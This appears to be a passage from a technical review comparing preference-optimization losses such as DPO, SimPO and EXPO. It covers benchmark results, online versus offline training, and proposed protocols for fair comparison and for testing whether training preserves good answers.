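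The proposed explanation for the split is that losses with separate targets keep pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity that could go to harder pairs. This is a hypothesis, supported by small controlled experiments. It is also a reason for caution about Cal-DPO, one of the calibrated losses meant to stop preferred responses from losing probability. EXPO's preference terms compare the two responses directly, so EXPO would probably perform like the first group, but the study did not include it.

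### Twenty variants on a mathematics benchmark

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the problems. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

The finding that these losses were "not significantly better" than DPO is weak. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and DPO-Positive scored 3.9 points above it, but the significance threshold was strict because the study made 19 comparisons. With five runs per loss and a spread of 2.3 points for DPO, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly seven or eight points. For twelve of the losses, all five runs ended with identical training losses, apparently because a bug gave each run the same data order,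 so it is unclear what the spread between those runs measures.

The result for SimPO may reflect its settings. Li did not tune each variant and ran SimPO with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. With these values, a pair's loss falls below log 2 only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the other response's by more than 5, so its tokens must typically be about 150 times as probable. With the values that Hu and colleagues used, a factor of 1.6 is enough.

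At 7 billion parameters the order changed. SimPO was best at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%. Formatting explains much of this, because the test counts an answer only if it has the required format. Under more lenient scoring, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points and the supervised model's rises by 3.9, so the gap between them shrinks from more than nine points to less than one. According to Li, the larger benchmark in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs but only one model size, so it could not have detected such a reversal.

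GSM8K also can't reveal the faults the theorems describe. Each problem has one correct answer, so π^δ is the right target. The models always chose their most likely token, so a model that had lost all its variety would score the same as one that had kept it. Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on three general benchmarks, and their scores stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's. This is mild evidence that training on mathematics does not affect other abilities, but a multiple-choice score changes only when the top answer changes, and those questions were not in the training data.

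Other groups have run variants as baselines and found little benefit over DPO. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), IPO, KTO and ORPO do not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews in a user's style. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also finds that KTO and other variants fail to beat DPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, although the paper's own method scores about six points higher than every baseline on Llama. New losses often beat DPO in the paper that introduces them but only match it in the next one, and none of these comparisons includes an independent test of EXPO.

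The choice of data can matter even when the loss stays the same. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five preference datasets using DPO. The Tülu project's dataset gave the best average results for both Llama and Qwen models, while a dataset of code preferences helped mainly with code.

### Data from the model in training

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that several groups have found online training, which samples new responses from the current policy, better than offline losses such as DPO, at least in some settings. They cite Tajwar and colleagues (2024), who recommend "suboptimal, on-policy data" for preference fine-tuning in their title, and Swamy and colleagues (2025), who examine the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning. In 2024, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* described a project in which switching to PPO on the same data raised the overall score by 1.2 points.

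Li found a larger gain on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of reinforcement learning that samples four answers per problem reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 26.6% and DPO scored 26.5%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the online method also learns from a direct check of each answer. Training on fresh samples can also reduce safety. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on pairs that the model had written itself lowered its refusal rate.

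Hu and colleagues' main reason to keep working on offline losses is that the evidence for online training comes mostly from comparisons with DPO or other ratio-based losses, so a better offline loss might close the gap. For example, DPO has been criticised because it can't use prompts without labelled responses, but the compositional EXPO loss can. They may be right, but they have not compared EXPO with an online method. The extra prompts also only pull the EXPO-trained model towards the reference model, and add no information about what people prefer.

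They also point out that many advocates of online training still use DPO or IPO, applied repeatedly to new samples, so the faults of these losses remain relevant. This argument is stronger, because if there are enough labels, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reference is fixed, collecting pairs from the current policy improves coverage but doesn't change DPO's target.

Their last reason is that offline training is simpler and cheaper, which suits prototypes and small budgets. In Li's study, reinforcement learning took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion, it cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and performed no better.

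### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison of losses should separate the effect of the loss from the effects of tuning, length and distance from the reference.

1. Start every loss from the same reference and use the same pairs. Give each loss the same number of settings, such as six values of λ and four learning rates. The ranges must differ, because λ means different things in DPO, IPO and EXPO. If the best value is at the edge of a range, extend it. Choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.
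2. Repeat the best settings with several random seeds. In Li's tests at 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.
3. Plot the win rate against KL(π‖π_ref) for every setting. To estimate the divergence, average log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. One loss is better than another if it wins more often at the same distance from the reference. For SimPO and ORPO, use the supervised starting model as the reference. Since the compositional EXPO loss penalises KL(π_ref‖π), it is fairer to plot that divergence as well.
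4. Report average length with both the raw and the length-controlled win rate, and read some of the answers. Interconnects describes models that scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but still rambled. Use judges from at least two developers, and check a sample of their verdicts against people.
5. Measure diversity under the same sampling settings as quality, and include the reference model. More variety is not always closer to π*, so use some prompts with a few short answers and compare how often the model gives each one with how often people prefer it.
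6. Report results separately for prompts that the reference already handled well.

Gorbatovski and colleagues do much of this, including the matched search and the plot of win rate against KL divergence. In that plot, the losses that compare responses directly reach higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlap.

### Testing preservation on real prompts

An overall win rate can rise while good answers get worse, as long as the weak ones improve more. To test whether training preserves good answers, a developer needs prompts on which the reference model is known to be right. The easiest to check are questions of taste with two short answers, because the developer can compute the model's exact probability for each answer and compare it with the share of people who prefer that answer.

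Suppose 200 people answer each question. The developer can use half of the votes to find questions where the reference model is within a few points of the vote share, and the other half to measure the error before and after training. Using the same votes for both would make the reference model look better than it is, because some questions would be selected only by luck. Questions that split people evenly are not useful here, since DPO leaves the odds between equally popular answers unchanged.

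The training data should mix these questions with others that the reference gets wrong, and should include many individual votes per question. With only one vote each, EXPO would also drift, and the test couldn't separate drift caused by the loss from drift caused by too few labels. Holding out some questions that the reference gets right would show whether any drift spreads to similar prompts.

The theory predicts that EXPO will change nothing where the reference already matches a two-to-one preference, while DPO at λ = 0.1 will raise the probability of the majority's answer from 67% to more than 99.9%. Trained models will move less, so the comparison should use settings at which each loss removes the same amount of error from the weak questions, such as half. Otherwise a loss could pass by barely changing the model.

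A loss preserves good behaviour if, at that setting, the error on the good questions stays at the reference's level across several seeds and values of λ. If DPO also preserves it, the preservation theorem has little practical importance for that kind of training. If the error moves away from the reference's level under DPO but not under EXPO, that would be the first direct evidence from a language model for EXPO's main claim.

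Longer answers have no vote share to match, so the developer can instead select prompts on which judges rated the reference highly, generate new answers from the reference and the trained model, and compare them. The trained model should win about half the time or more and keep the reference's variety. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 points, so the test can fairly reliably detect a drop from 50% to about 43%. A high win rate with much less variety would mean the model had moved towards π^δ, which is a failure only if the developer wanted π*.
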